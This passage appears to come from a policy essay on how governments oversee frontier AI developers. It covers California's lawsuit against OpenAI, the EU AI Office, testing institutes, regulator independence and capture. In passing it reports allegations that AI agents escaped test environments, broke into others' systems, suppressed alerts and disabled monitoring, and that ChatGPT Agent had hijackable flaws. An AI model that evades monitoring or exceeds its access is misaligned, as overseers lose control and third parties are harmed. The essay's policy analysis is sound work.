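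Silence is also ambiguous under SB 53. If California's Office of Emergency Services receives no incident report from a developer, there may have been no incident, or the developer may have missed it, decided that it didn't qualify or concealed it. Legislators could reduce the ambiguity by requiring each developer to sign a quarterly statement listing any reportable incidents, or stating that there were none, and explaining how it checked. A developer would find it harder to defend a false statement than a failure to report. New York City could likewise have required every large employer to declare whether it uses a hiring tool and why it thinks the law does or doesn't apply.

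### California's case against OpenAI

California's investigation of OpenAI shows what an authority with stronger legal powers can do, and where its work can still stall. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. At the end of September 2026 he then served a subpoena, a formal demand for information, as part of a wider inquiry into other incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information about the incident and its response.

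California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about both. It also alleges that, before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and that the company's culture put growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these allegations.

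The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It says the company answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions". KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also alleges the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

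The inquiry produced one important figure, the complaint's count of more than 80 losses of control during testing. KPBS reports that, according to the state, this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK points out that these are losses of control OpenAI reported itself, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, though Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" could give the impression of 80 attacks. Without details, outsiders can't tell how many were serious.

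#### The laws California used

The complaint's title page cites two laws, neither of which is SB 53. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues under this law that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety and let agents enter other people's systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. California added it to its Civil Code in 1872. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

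The complaint's introduction doesn't mention SB 53 either, and press reports of the full filing describe only these two claims, so SB 53 does not appear to be a separate ground for the suit. It could still come in indirectly, because the word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff use a breach of another statute to prove unfair competition.

California had already said that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The lack of a claim for breaking a safety framework is more surprising, because the complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which sounds very close to the breach that SB 53 penalises. Those policies may not have been part of the published framework, or the framework may have been too vague to support a case. The Unfair Competition Law is also easier to use here because it covers misleading statements about any risk, not only catastrophic risk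 as SB 53 defines it.

The first large American enforcement case against a frontier developer over runaway agents rests mainly on general laws, so a state could bring a similar case without its own frontier AI statute. A multistate coalition is also relying on general laws, asserting that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Private groups filed their own unfair-competition suit against five developers four days before California filed its suit, as Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) shows.

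SB 53 may still help such cases, because a prosecutor can use a published framework as evidence in a suit under another law. But OpenAI published a framework before SB 53 required it, so this case does little to show that the law helps in this way.

Nobody knows in advance, however, how far a general law reaches, and courts have disagreed about public nuisance. Santa Clara County sued paint companies in 2000 over lead in old houses, and the case ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids because it thought the state had stretched nuisance law too far. OpenAI can argue that California is doing the same with software tests, and that dispute can last many years, as the paint case did.

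#### What the state could win

The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits and civil penalties. The penalties are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, IBTimes UK reports. There are two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of them, the maximum would be

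80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which the $40 billion company in the earlier example takes in every five minutes or so.

A court could count violations very differently. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but there were more than 240,000 violations, most of them individual pieces of marketing material. The claim that OpenAI misled its customers and the public could therefore bring far larger penalties than the claim about the agents.

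Court orders may matter more than either. Suppose a judge required better isolation before further tests, and this delayed a new model by a week. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $770 million a week, so losing even 1% of that would cost it more than the $5 million it had saved. An order can also address the danger directly, while a fine leaves that to the company. But a judge who writes such an order needs to know which safeguards work, and OpenAI holds much of the evidence.

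OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. Anthropic and Meta have indeed said that their systems also broke into places they shouldn't have, but Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Similar problems at other companies also wouldn't show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

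A harder problem for the state is that its case relies partly on what OpenAI chose to publish. According to the Associated Press, the complaint cites the company's October report that agents used internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a later OpenAI paper which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that prosecutors will use what they disclose against them. If so, the suit could make voluntary disclosure rarer while making unsafe testing more expensive. Mandatory reporting reduces this problem because a company that must report anyway gains less by staying silent, provided that someone would catch it.

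Bonta also had reasons to leave the company alone. According to the Los Angeles Times, California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and this investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued within about seven weeks of announcing the subpoena, so his office was at least willing to act quickly against a company that benefits the state.

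The alleged stonewalling shows a weakness in the subpoena. If a company withholds documents, the Attorney General has to ask a judge to order their release. Filing suit gives the state another way to demand evidence, but a court also supervises that process and sets its schedule. The European Union gives its regulator a more direct power.

### The European AI Office

Under the AI Act, a company breaks the law if it fails to answer the Commission's formal request for information or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum fine is the same as for other breaches. The Commission can also fine a provider that refuses access to a model for evaluation. If OpenAI had responded to such a request the way California says it responded to the subpoenas, the Commission could have fined it without first proving that its testing was unsafe.

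The AI Office may begin by talking informally with the company, and can then require documents, stating why it needs them and by when. If these steps don't settle the matter, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to the source code. A scientific panel of up to 60 experts can alert the Office to a model that seems to pose a systemic risk. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. A fine within months of the powers starting in August 2026 would therefore have been surprising, even against an uncooperative company.

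The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act suggests how long AI cases might take. It opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, in December 2025. The breaches included a misleading verification badge, a poor public record of advertisements and a failure to give researchers access to data. A frontier developer could release several generations of models in two years.

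In 2025 the Commission put the Office's staff at more than 125, including lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators. Only some of them work on the safety of general-purpose models, because the Office also promotes AI research and industry. Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body in a jurisdiction of this size might need hundreds of people for auditing alone. Press reports put the Office's initial budget at €46.5 million, about what the developer with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in every half-day.

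The Office can buy some expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Contractors can run tests, but the Office still needs staff who know which tests to order and whether to believe the results. The contractors may also want work from the developers whose models they test.

National authorities add less to the supervision of frontier developers than one would expect from their number. The AI Act required all 27 member states to designate authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. Each state must also give its authorities adequate money and staff who understand AI, data and the relevant law, but designating an authority doesn't guarantee that it will have them. Italy's AI law of September 2025 gave the work to two existing agencies, one for digital government and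 one for cybersecurity, but public bodies were generally expected to do it with the resources they already had.

These gaps matter less for general-purpose models than for AI systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, which national authorities supervise. Still, a national authority may be the first to hear about a serious incident in its country and can ask the Commission to use its powers, but an authority with no staff would probably pass on very little to the Commission.

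### Testing by consent

The UK AI Security Institute has the staff to test frontier models but no legal right to see them. In 2025 it reported having more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, so it probably had more people able to do this testing than any regulator with the power to fine a developer.

Relying on developers' consent worked poorly at first. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not let the British institute test their models before release, months after the government announced they would. Access then improved. The institute and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, published joint pre-release tests of an Anthropic model in November 2024 and an OpenAI model in December.

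Developers sometimes act on what these bodies find. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. Combined with another known technique, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. It also said the British institute had sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to changes.

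This account comes from OpenAI, which benefits from appearing cooperative. If it is accurate, expert advice changed a developer's conduct without any threat of a fine, so penalties aren't necessary for every kind of change. Under the deterrence model, OpenAI had reason to follow the advice anyway, because fixing the flaws was cheap and leaving them open would have put its own customers and reputation at risk. Testing by consent is less likely to change a developer's conduct when the tester's advice would mean delaying a profitable release.

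Voluntary access also affects what testers can say, because an institute may worry that it will lose access to the next model if it publishes a damaging report. Even if it never softens a finding, it has to negotiate how long it gets for testing, which safeguards the developer switches off and what it may publish. A legal right of access would let it settle these matters without the developer's permission. The law would have to keep trade secrets and dangerous findings confidential, and some developers might share less with testers informally.

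### The people available in California and New York

Much less is known about the staff who will enforce the American state laws. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The announcement doesn't show how many he later hired. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, which suggests the office can put together a serious legal team, but it gives little indication of how many engineers help them.

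The Office of Emergency Services mostly handles wildfires, earthquakes and floods. It also houses the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, so some of its staff could understand a report of a model breaking into a computer network. They may be less able to judge whether a model deceived its developer during training.

New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services has a better source of money because it can charge its running costs to large developers. The department has long paid for bank and insurance supervision this way, and it has enforced cybersecurity rules on financial companies since 2017. But no headcount for the new office appears to be public, and most of its duties don't begin until January 2027.

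| Authority | Can it compel information? | Can it penalise? | Known resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, including access to models | Yes, through the Commission | More than 125 staff for all its work in 2025; reported initial budget of €46.5 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 |
| California Attorney General | Yes, with a court's help if a company resists | Only by suing | Planned to hire an AI expert and technologists |
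| California Office of Emergency Services | It receives mandatory reports but cannot inspect | No | AI staff unknown; has a cybersecurity centre |
| New York's new office | It receives mandatory reports and can make rules | $1,000 a day for failures over disclosure statements | Staff unknown; developers pay its costs |

The number of people a state needs depends heavily on what developers must report. To use invented figures again, suppose eight large developers each send four internal-risk summaries a year, and a specialist spends five days on each. That is 160 days of work, which one person could do. If the state widened its definition of an incident and each developer reported 80 incidents a year, at three days per report, the office would need another 1,920 days of work, or about nine more specialists working 220 days a year. Nine specialists would be a small expense for California, less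 than the cost of one large lawsuit.

Hiring specialists may be harder than paying for their posts. Frontier developers want the same people and can offer them shares and much higher salaries. A state could borrow specialists from universities, share a team with other states or ask CAISI for help. California and New York have nearly identical definitions, so one team could read most reports for both, although each state would need a way to share confidential filings. A shared team would also let a small state enforce a law like SB 53 without finding its own specialists.

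## How independent must an oversight body be?

An oversight body with strong legal powers and expert staff may still not use them, because its head fears dismissal or its engineers hope for jobs at the companies they inspect. A body is independent of government if politicians can't direct its decisions in individual cases, and independent of industry if the companies it oversees can't. It can have one without the other. For example, a commission may depend on companies for nearly all its information even if ministers can't dismiss its members.

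Either kind can exist on paper only. Formal independence is the protection written into law, and actual independence is how far a body really decides for itself. Four arrangements are meant to protect it:

| Protection | Against government | Against industry |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Fixed terms that outlast a government; dismissal only for misconduct or similar causes | No heads who own shares in a regulated company or have just left one |
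| Budget | Income that politicians can't cut to punish a decision | Income that no single company can withhold |
| Staff careers | Protection from political dismissal | Competitive pay; a waiting period before joining a regulated company |
| Publication | A right to publish without a minister's approval | Companies can protect genuine secrets but can't veto findings |

Protecting an oversight body from one source of pressure can expose it to another. A levy on companies, like the one New York can charge large developers, makes an agency less dependent on the legislature's annual budget, but it can also make the agency reluctant to lose the companies that pay it. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and those banks could choose a different regulator. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the office's supervision in 2007, and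 Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis. New York's levy carries less of this risk because a developer can't switch supervisors without withdrawing its models from the state.

### Do legal guarantees produce independence?

In 2002 the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi devised a widely used measure of formal independence. He scored the statutes of European regulators from 0 to 1 on questions about the agency's head, its board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its powers. For example, a term of office of more than eight years for the head scores 1, and no fixed term scores 0. Gilardi found that governments gave more independence to regulators of markets they had opened to competition, such as telecoms and electricity. He thought they did so to reassure investors that politicians wouldn't change the rules later.

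The index measures only the independence an agency has in law. In *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007), Martino Maggetti compared 16 European regulators and found that this formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. An agency's age and its ties to regulators in other countries also mattered.

Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop reached a more hopeful result in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013). They used the turnover of agency heads as a sign of political influence, and found that agencies with stronger legal protection tended to be more independent in practice. The two studies are compatible, because a legal guarantee can help on average without being necessary or sufficient in every case. Turnover is an imperfect measure, because a regulator who always does what the minister wants may serve a full term.

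Governments can also respond to a regulator's legal independence by appointing political allies. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik studied more than 700 senior appointments to regulators in 16 West European countries and found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job if the agency was more independent in law. A minister who can't dismiss a regulator later has a stronger reason to choose an ally at the start. Rules that limit removal therefore need to be combined with rules on appointment, such as a required qualification or the consent of the opposition.

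All of this research concerns independence from politicians, so an agency could score close to 1 on Gilardi's index and still do whatever the industry wants.

### How capture happens

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They can do this without bribery, because a few companies with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of people who each have a little at stake. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes a weak form of regulatory capture in which supervisors become too deferential to the companies they oversee. He thinks the danger is greatest when the companies know much more than the supervisors and can pay far higher salaries.

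Dependence on industry for expertise is probably the hardest kind to avoid. A regulator that can't judge a technical claim has to ask the company that made it, or someone trained there. Officials may then come to share the company's view of which risks are realistic. Testing bodies without legal powers similarly depend on companies for access to models.

The evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of a job in industry makes officials more lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and these patents were of lower quality. But a study of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, by Ed deHaan and colleagues, found that those who later joined private law firms had mostly enforced the rules more aggressively. A lawyer can impress a future employer by winning hard cases, while an examiner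 can please one by approving its applications. Safety testers at an AI agency could face either incentive, because a developer might value someone who found a serious flaw in its model but might not want to hire the official who delayed its release.

A ban on moving to industry would reduce the temptation but also make recruitment harder. Wills suggests that governments attract talented people by offering them a chance to serve the public and real authority to make decisions. This works better if the agency has such authority.

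### What the Fukushima inquiry found

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and cut off the power that cooled its reactors, and three of them melted down. The Diet, Japan's parliament, set up an independent commission chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor. It interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012 that the accident was "manmade".

The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between regulating and promoting it. The agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut all power. The agency knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk, but didn't order it to act. In the early 1990s a second body, the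 Nuclear Safety Commission, had asked the power companies themselves to draft the reasons for not planning for a long loss of power.

In this case, dependence on government and dependence on industry reinforced each other. The ministry wanted the reactors to run, the companies had the expertise, and a strict inspector would have displeased both.

Japan replaced the agency in September 2012 with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the industry ministry. The prime minister appoints its five members with the Diet's consent, and the law restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority's stricter standards applied to existing reactors as well as new ones, so owners had to satisfy the authority before restarting their reactors. In November 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because an active fault might lie beneath it, the first such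 refusal under the new standards.

This is good evidence that the new authority could say no, though a frightened public and stricter standards would have made any regulator bolder. The new law didn't end political influence. In 2022 it emerged that the authority's staff had met privately with industry ministry officials about letting reactors run longer. The authority's members, who normally agreed, approved the change the following February by four votes to one.

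### What the 737 MAX inquiry found

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a flight-control system called MCAS, which could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. In September 2020, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its Democratic majority staff's report on the causes.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft but delegates much of the checking to employees of the manufacturer. At Boeing, these employees worked on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions. The committee staff found several cases in which these employees knew of a problem and didn't tell the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, for example, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic.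 Boeing didn't tell the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who replied reported possible undue pressure.

The staff also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected to safety requirements, so the problem extended beyond the people on Boeing's payroll. In 1996, more than 20 years before the crashes, Congress had largely removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation. Separating promotion from regulation, as Japan did in 2012, may therefore be useful but not enough.

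Money helps explain why the FAA delegated so much. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself. Congress kept delegation in its December 2020 reform, but required the FAA to approve the individuals who do the delegated work, banned companies from interfering with them, and made manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems.

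An expert panel created by that law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit but that managers could still retaliate against its members. A month earlier, part of the fuselage had blown off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. The cause was a manufacturing fault rather than a certification fault, so the accident is weak evidence about the delegation reform, but it showed that Boeing's safety problems hadn't ended.

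Job security for the head of the regulator would not by itself have prevented either disaster. Boeing influenced the FAA through knowledge, staff and access to senior managers, and a fixed term affects none of these. AI developers have even more freedom than Boeing had, because the American state laws let them release a model without anyone's approval.

### Trump v. Slaughter and the Federal Trade Commission

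US law used to protect many federal regulators from the president. The best-known model was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Congress gave it five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms and allowed no more than three from one party, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

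In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners without giving any of those reasons. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) notes that their dismissal letters mentioned only a conflict with the administration's priorities. One of the commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, challenged her removal. A lower court ruled in her favour, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 Supreme Court decision that had upheld the same protection.

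The Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, that officials who use that power are his subordinates, and that he must therefore be able to remove them. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that the FTC now enforces about 80 statutes, and considered that work plainly executive. According to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the ruling turns the commissioners into at-will employees and effectively ends the requirement that both parties be represented.

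DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) concludes that the ruling lets the president remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will, not only the FTC's. The Federal Reserve is an exception, at least for now. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the court let Lisa Cook stay on the Federal Reserve's board while her case continues.

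Congress therefore can't create a federal commission to investigate and fine AI developers and also protect its members from dismissal by the president. The court left a small opening for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power", which might cover a body that only advises or does research. The ruling concerns the president's subordinates, so it doesn't affect state attorneys general.

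The FTC's inquiry into AI companies is an early test. The commission opened it in the summer of 2026 to examine possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) and later coverage. In mid-October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It also planned to question their top executives, according to a source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

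So the loss of formal independence didn't stop the commission from acting, even though Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax" the month before. But the president can replace a chairman who presses too hard, or encourage one to pursue a company he dislikes. The current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead a White House task force meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an eventual settlement or decision to close the case reflects the evidence or his task force role. A commissioner from the other party, with access to the same documents, could once have published a dissent.

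### How independent are the AI bodies?

None of the main AI bodies has all four protections:

| Body | Appointment and removal | Budget | Staff careers | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The Commission chooses and can move its head | EU budget | EU staff rules, including limits on jobs after leaving | The Commission decides |
| CAISI | No protected term for its director | $10 million a year | Federal employment rules; frequent changes at the top | Stopped publishing its evaluations in 2026 |
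| FTC | The president can remove commissioners at will | Congress | Federal employment rules; many lawyers move to private firms | Can publish, except for trade secrets |
| Attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois | Voters elect them for four years | State legislature | State employment rules | Can publish complaints, with secret material removed |
| External auditors under the White House accord | The company chooses its auditor | No public funding | The auditor may want repeat business | No duty to publish |

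#### The AI Office

The AI Office has some distance from national politics because it is part of the Commission. The EU's treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and the European Parliament can dismiss them only as a group. But the office has no protection from the Commission itself, which also promotes European AI companies and negotiates trade with the United States. EU law requires data protection authorities to be completely independent, but legislators didn't apply this stronger model to the AI Office.

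In September 2025, the European Commission postponed a planned competition fine on Google after its trade commissioner objected, according to press reports. Washington was threatening tariffs over European digital rules at the time. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine within days. The case shows that trade officials can delay enforcement, though they don't always prevent it. They could also delay a fine on an American AI developer, since it would go through the same institution.

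#### CAISI

The US government's AI testing body has had three names in three years. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and also told it to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). None of these changes needed a vote in Congress. Since 2025 the body has had to test American models while defending the companies that make them, a conflict similar to the one Japan's nuclear agency had.

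Its leadership has been even less stable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the center's parent institute became acting director, Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. By Hanretty and Koop's reasoning, this turnover suggests that the center has little actual independence, although people also resign for private reasons.

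CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in about April the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. By August, Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. By October, according to the CNA article, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, where an official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. This sequence is consistent with political control over publication, but nobody has shown that the White House told the centre to stop publishing, and a lack of staff could also explain why it stopped.

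The Commerce Department may also be exposed to industry pressure. Its agents spent months investigating a customer of the chip maker Nvidia for suspected smuggling. They stopped after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the Justice Department took over the case, according to *New York Times* reporting described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Commerce Department said it had followed proper procedure, and a transfer to prosecutors can indicate that a case is serious. Even so, no legal barrier stops a developer from approaching a testing centre inside the department in a similar way.

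#### Elected attorneys general

Neither the president nor the governor can dismiss the attorneys general who enforce the state AI laws, so they have stronger protection than any federal regulator has after *Slaughter*. Eight attorneys general used this independence to sue OpenAI over alleged consumer protection violations in October 2026, as Engadget reported, and California's suit followed in November.

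Elections create a different dependence because candidates need donations, publicity and votes. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI about five weeks before the November election and filed his lawsuit 13 days after it. Those dates don't show that votes motivated him, but a prosecutor who wants publicity may prefer a famous defendant to a more dangerous company that few voters know. An office's priorities can also change with the winner. Democrats took over attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in that election, according to Lau and colleagues.

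Public opinion currently favours action. In a poll cited by CBS News, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. But an elected enforcer has less reason to pursue a technical breach once the public loses interest.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of control inside and around each company:

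- technical controls that monitor models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Under the accord, every layer of oversight reports to the company's own board. The accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company that dislikes its auditor can presumably hire another, and nothing requires it to tell the public. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until that happens, the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally"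 binding.

Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. Five days later he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The force answers directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether companies kept to the accord.

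The force's leaders have close links to business. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* reports that Scott Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology, and that Emil Michael was a senior executive at Uber. A career in industry doesn't prove that an overseer serves industry's interests. Clayton was a corporate lawyer before he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions under him. But an overseer who wants American companies to win a race has a reason to tolerate risks, even without a financial stake.

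The accord could still have some legal effect. The FTC can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, so a company that advertised its external audits and then skipped them might face a case. After *Slaughter*, a commission the president controls would decide whether to bring it.

### The case for staying close to elected leaders

There is a serious democratic objection to making an oversight body independent. A regulator that delays a model to reduce a small chance of catastrophe also delays whatever good the model would do. People disagree about that trade-off, and an unelected official whom nobody can dismiss has a weak claim to settle it for them. Roberts raised this objection in *Slaughter*, arguing that officials must answer to the president so that the president can answer to the people. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the ruling lets a president defy the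 laws he is supposed to carry out. Congress, which is also elected, had chosen to protect the commissioners from dismissal.

Some evidence suggests that elections make regulators more responsive. In *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003), Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate compared American states and found lower household electricity prices where voters elected the utility regulators. They reasoned that voters choose a governor on many issues, so an appointed regulator can favour the industry and the governor will lose few votes over it. The result may not apply to frontier AI, because voters see their electricity bills every month but can't see whether a developer skipped a test.

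A body close to political leaders may also get more money and better access. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce whose chair reported directly to the prime minister, and its budget is about eight times CAISI's. Associated Press reported that some people welcome CAISI's move towards the White House because they hope it will bring more prominence and funding. There was no sign of either by November. That prime minister wanted to be known for AI safety, but CAISI is moving closer to a president who doubts the danger. Closeness to a leader helps only while that leader cares about the work, and no statute protects the British institute from a minister who doesn't.

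An oversight body can also gain independence without formal protection. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), Daniel Carpenter showed how the US Post Office and Department of Agriculture won considerable freedom around 1900, although presidents appointed their heads. They built a reputation for competence among farmers, businesses and reformers, which made it politically risky to overrule them. An AI body could do something similar, but it would have to publish good work that people outside government value, and CAISI's silence makes this harder.

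The democratic objection is strongest for decisions, such as whether to restrict a model, and much weaker for questions of fact. Voters don't need to decide whether an agent escaped from its test environment. Governments could therefore let an independent body test models and publish what it finds, and leave elected leaders to decide how to respond. The US National Transportation Safety Board divides the work this way. It investigates plane crashes, publishes the probable cause and recommends changes, but can't force the FAA to adopt them.

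In the United States, such a body might be allowed under *Slaughter*, which left room for independent agencies without executive power. Congress could also place it in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and can't be removed by the president. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so this body could test models and publish the results but not fine anyone. It would need the developers' consent or a congressional subpoena to examine their models.

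## What does the rule of law add?

A regulator that is independent of ministers and companies can still fail if a rich company ignores its orders or if the regulator's own officials use their powers unfairly. The rule of law guards against both failures. It means that public, general rules bind government and companies alike, and that independent courts apply them.

Philosophers disagree about how much the rule of law includes. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal theorist Lon Fuller listed eight requirements, including that rules be general, public and clear, that they apply only to later conduct, and that officials follow the rules they announce. Joseph Raz, in *The Rule of Law and Its Virtue* (1977), added independent courts. He thought a state could meet all these requirements and still have unjust laws, and compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which is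 useful for both good and bad purposes. The British judge Tom Bingham preferred a broader definition that includes basic rights. In *The Rule of Law* (2010), he argued that a state that savagely persecutes part of its own people doesn't observe the rule of law, even if it drafts its statutes carefully.

The narrow definition covers most of what AI oversight needs. But a clear, public and properly enforced rule could still forbid a developer from criticising the government, and only the broader definition explains what would be wrong with that.

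Courts help an authority compel a powerful company to comply. If OpenAI withholds documents from California's Attorney General, a judge can order it to hand them over, and a company that defies the order faces penalties that grow until it complies. Courts also stop the authority from demanding things the law doesn't allow. This limit helps the authority too, because a company that trusts judges to block unreasonable demands has less reason to fight reasonable ones.

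### Rules that fit a country's institutions

Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller's *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994) compares telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. A telephone company spends heavily on cables it can't move. Once the cables are in the ground, a government can please voters by forcing prices below what the company needs to recover its money, and a company that expects this won't invest.

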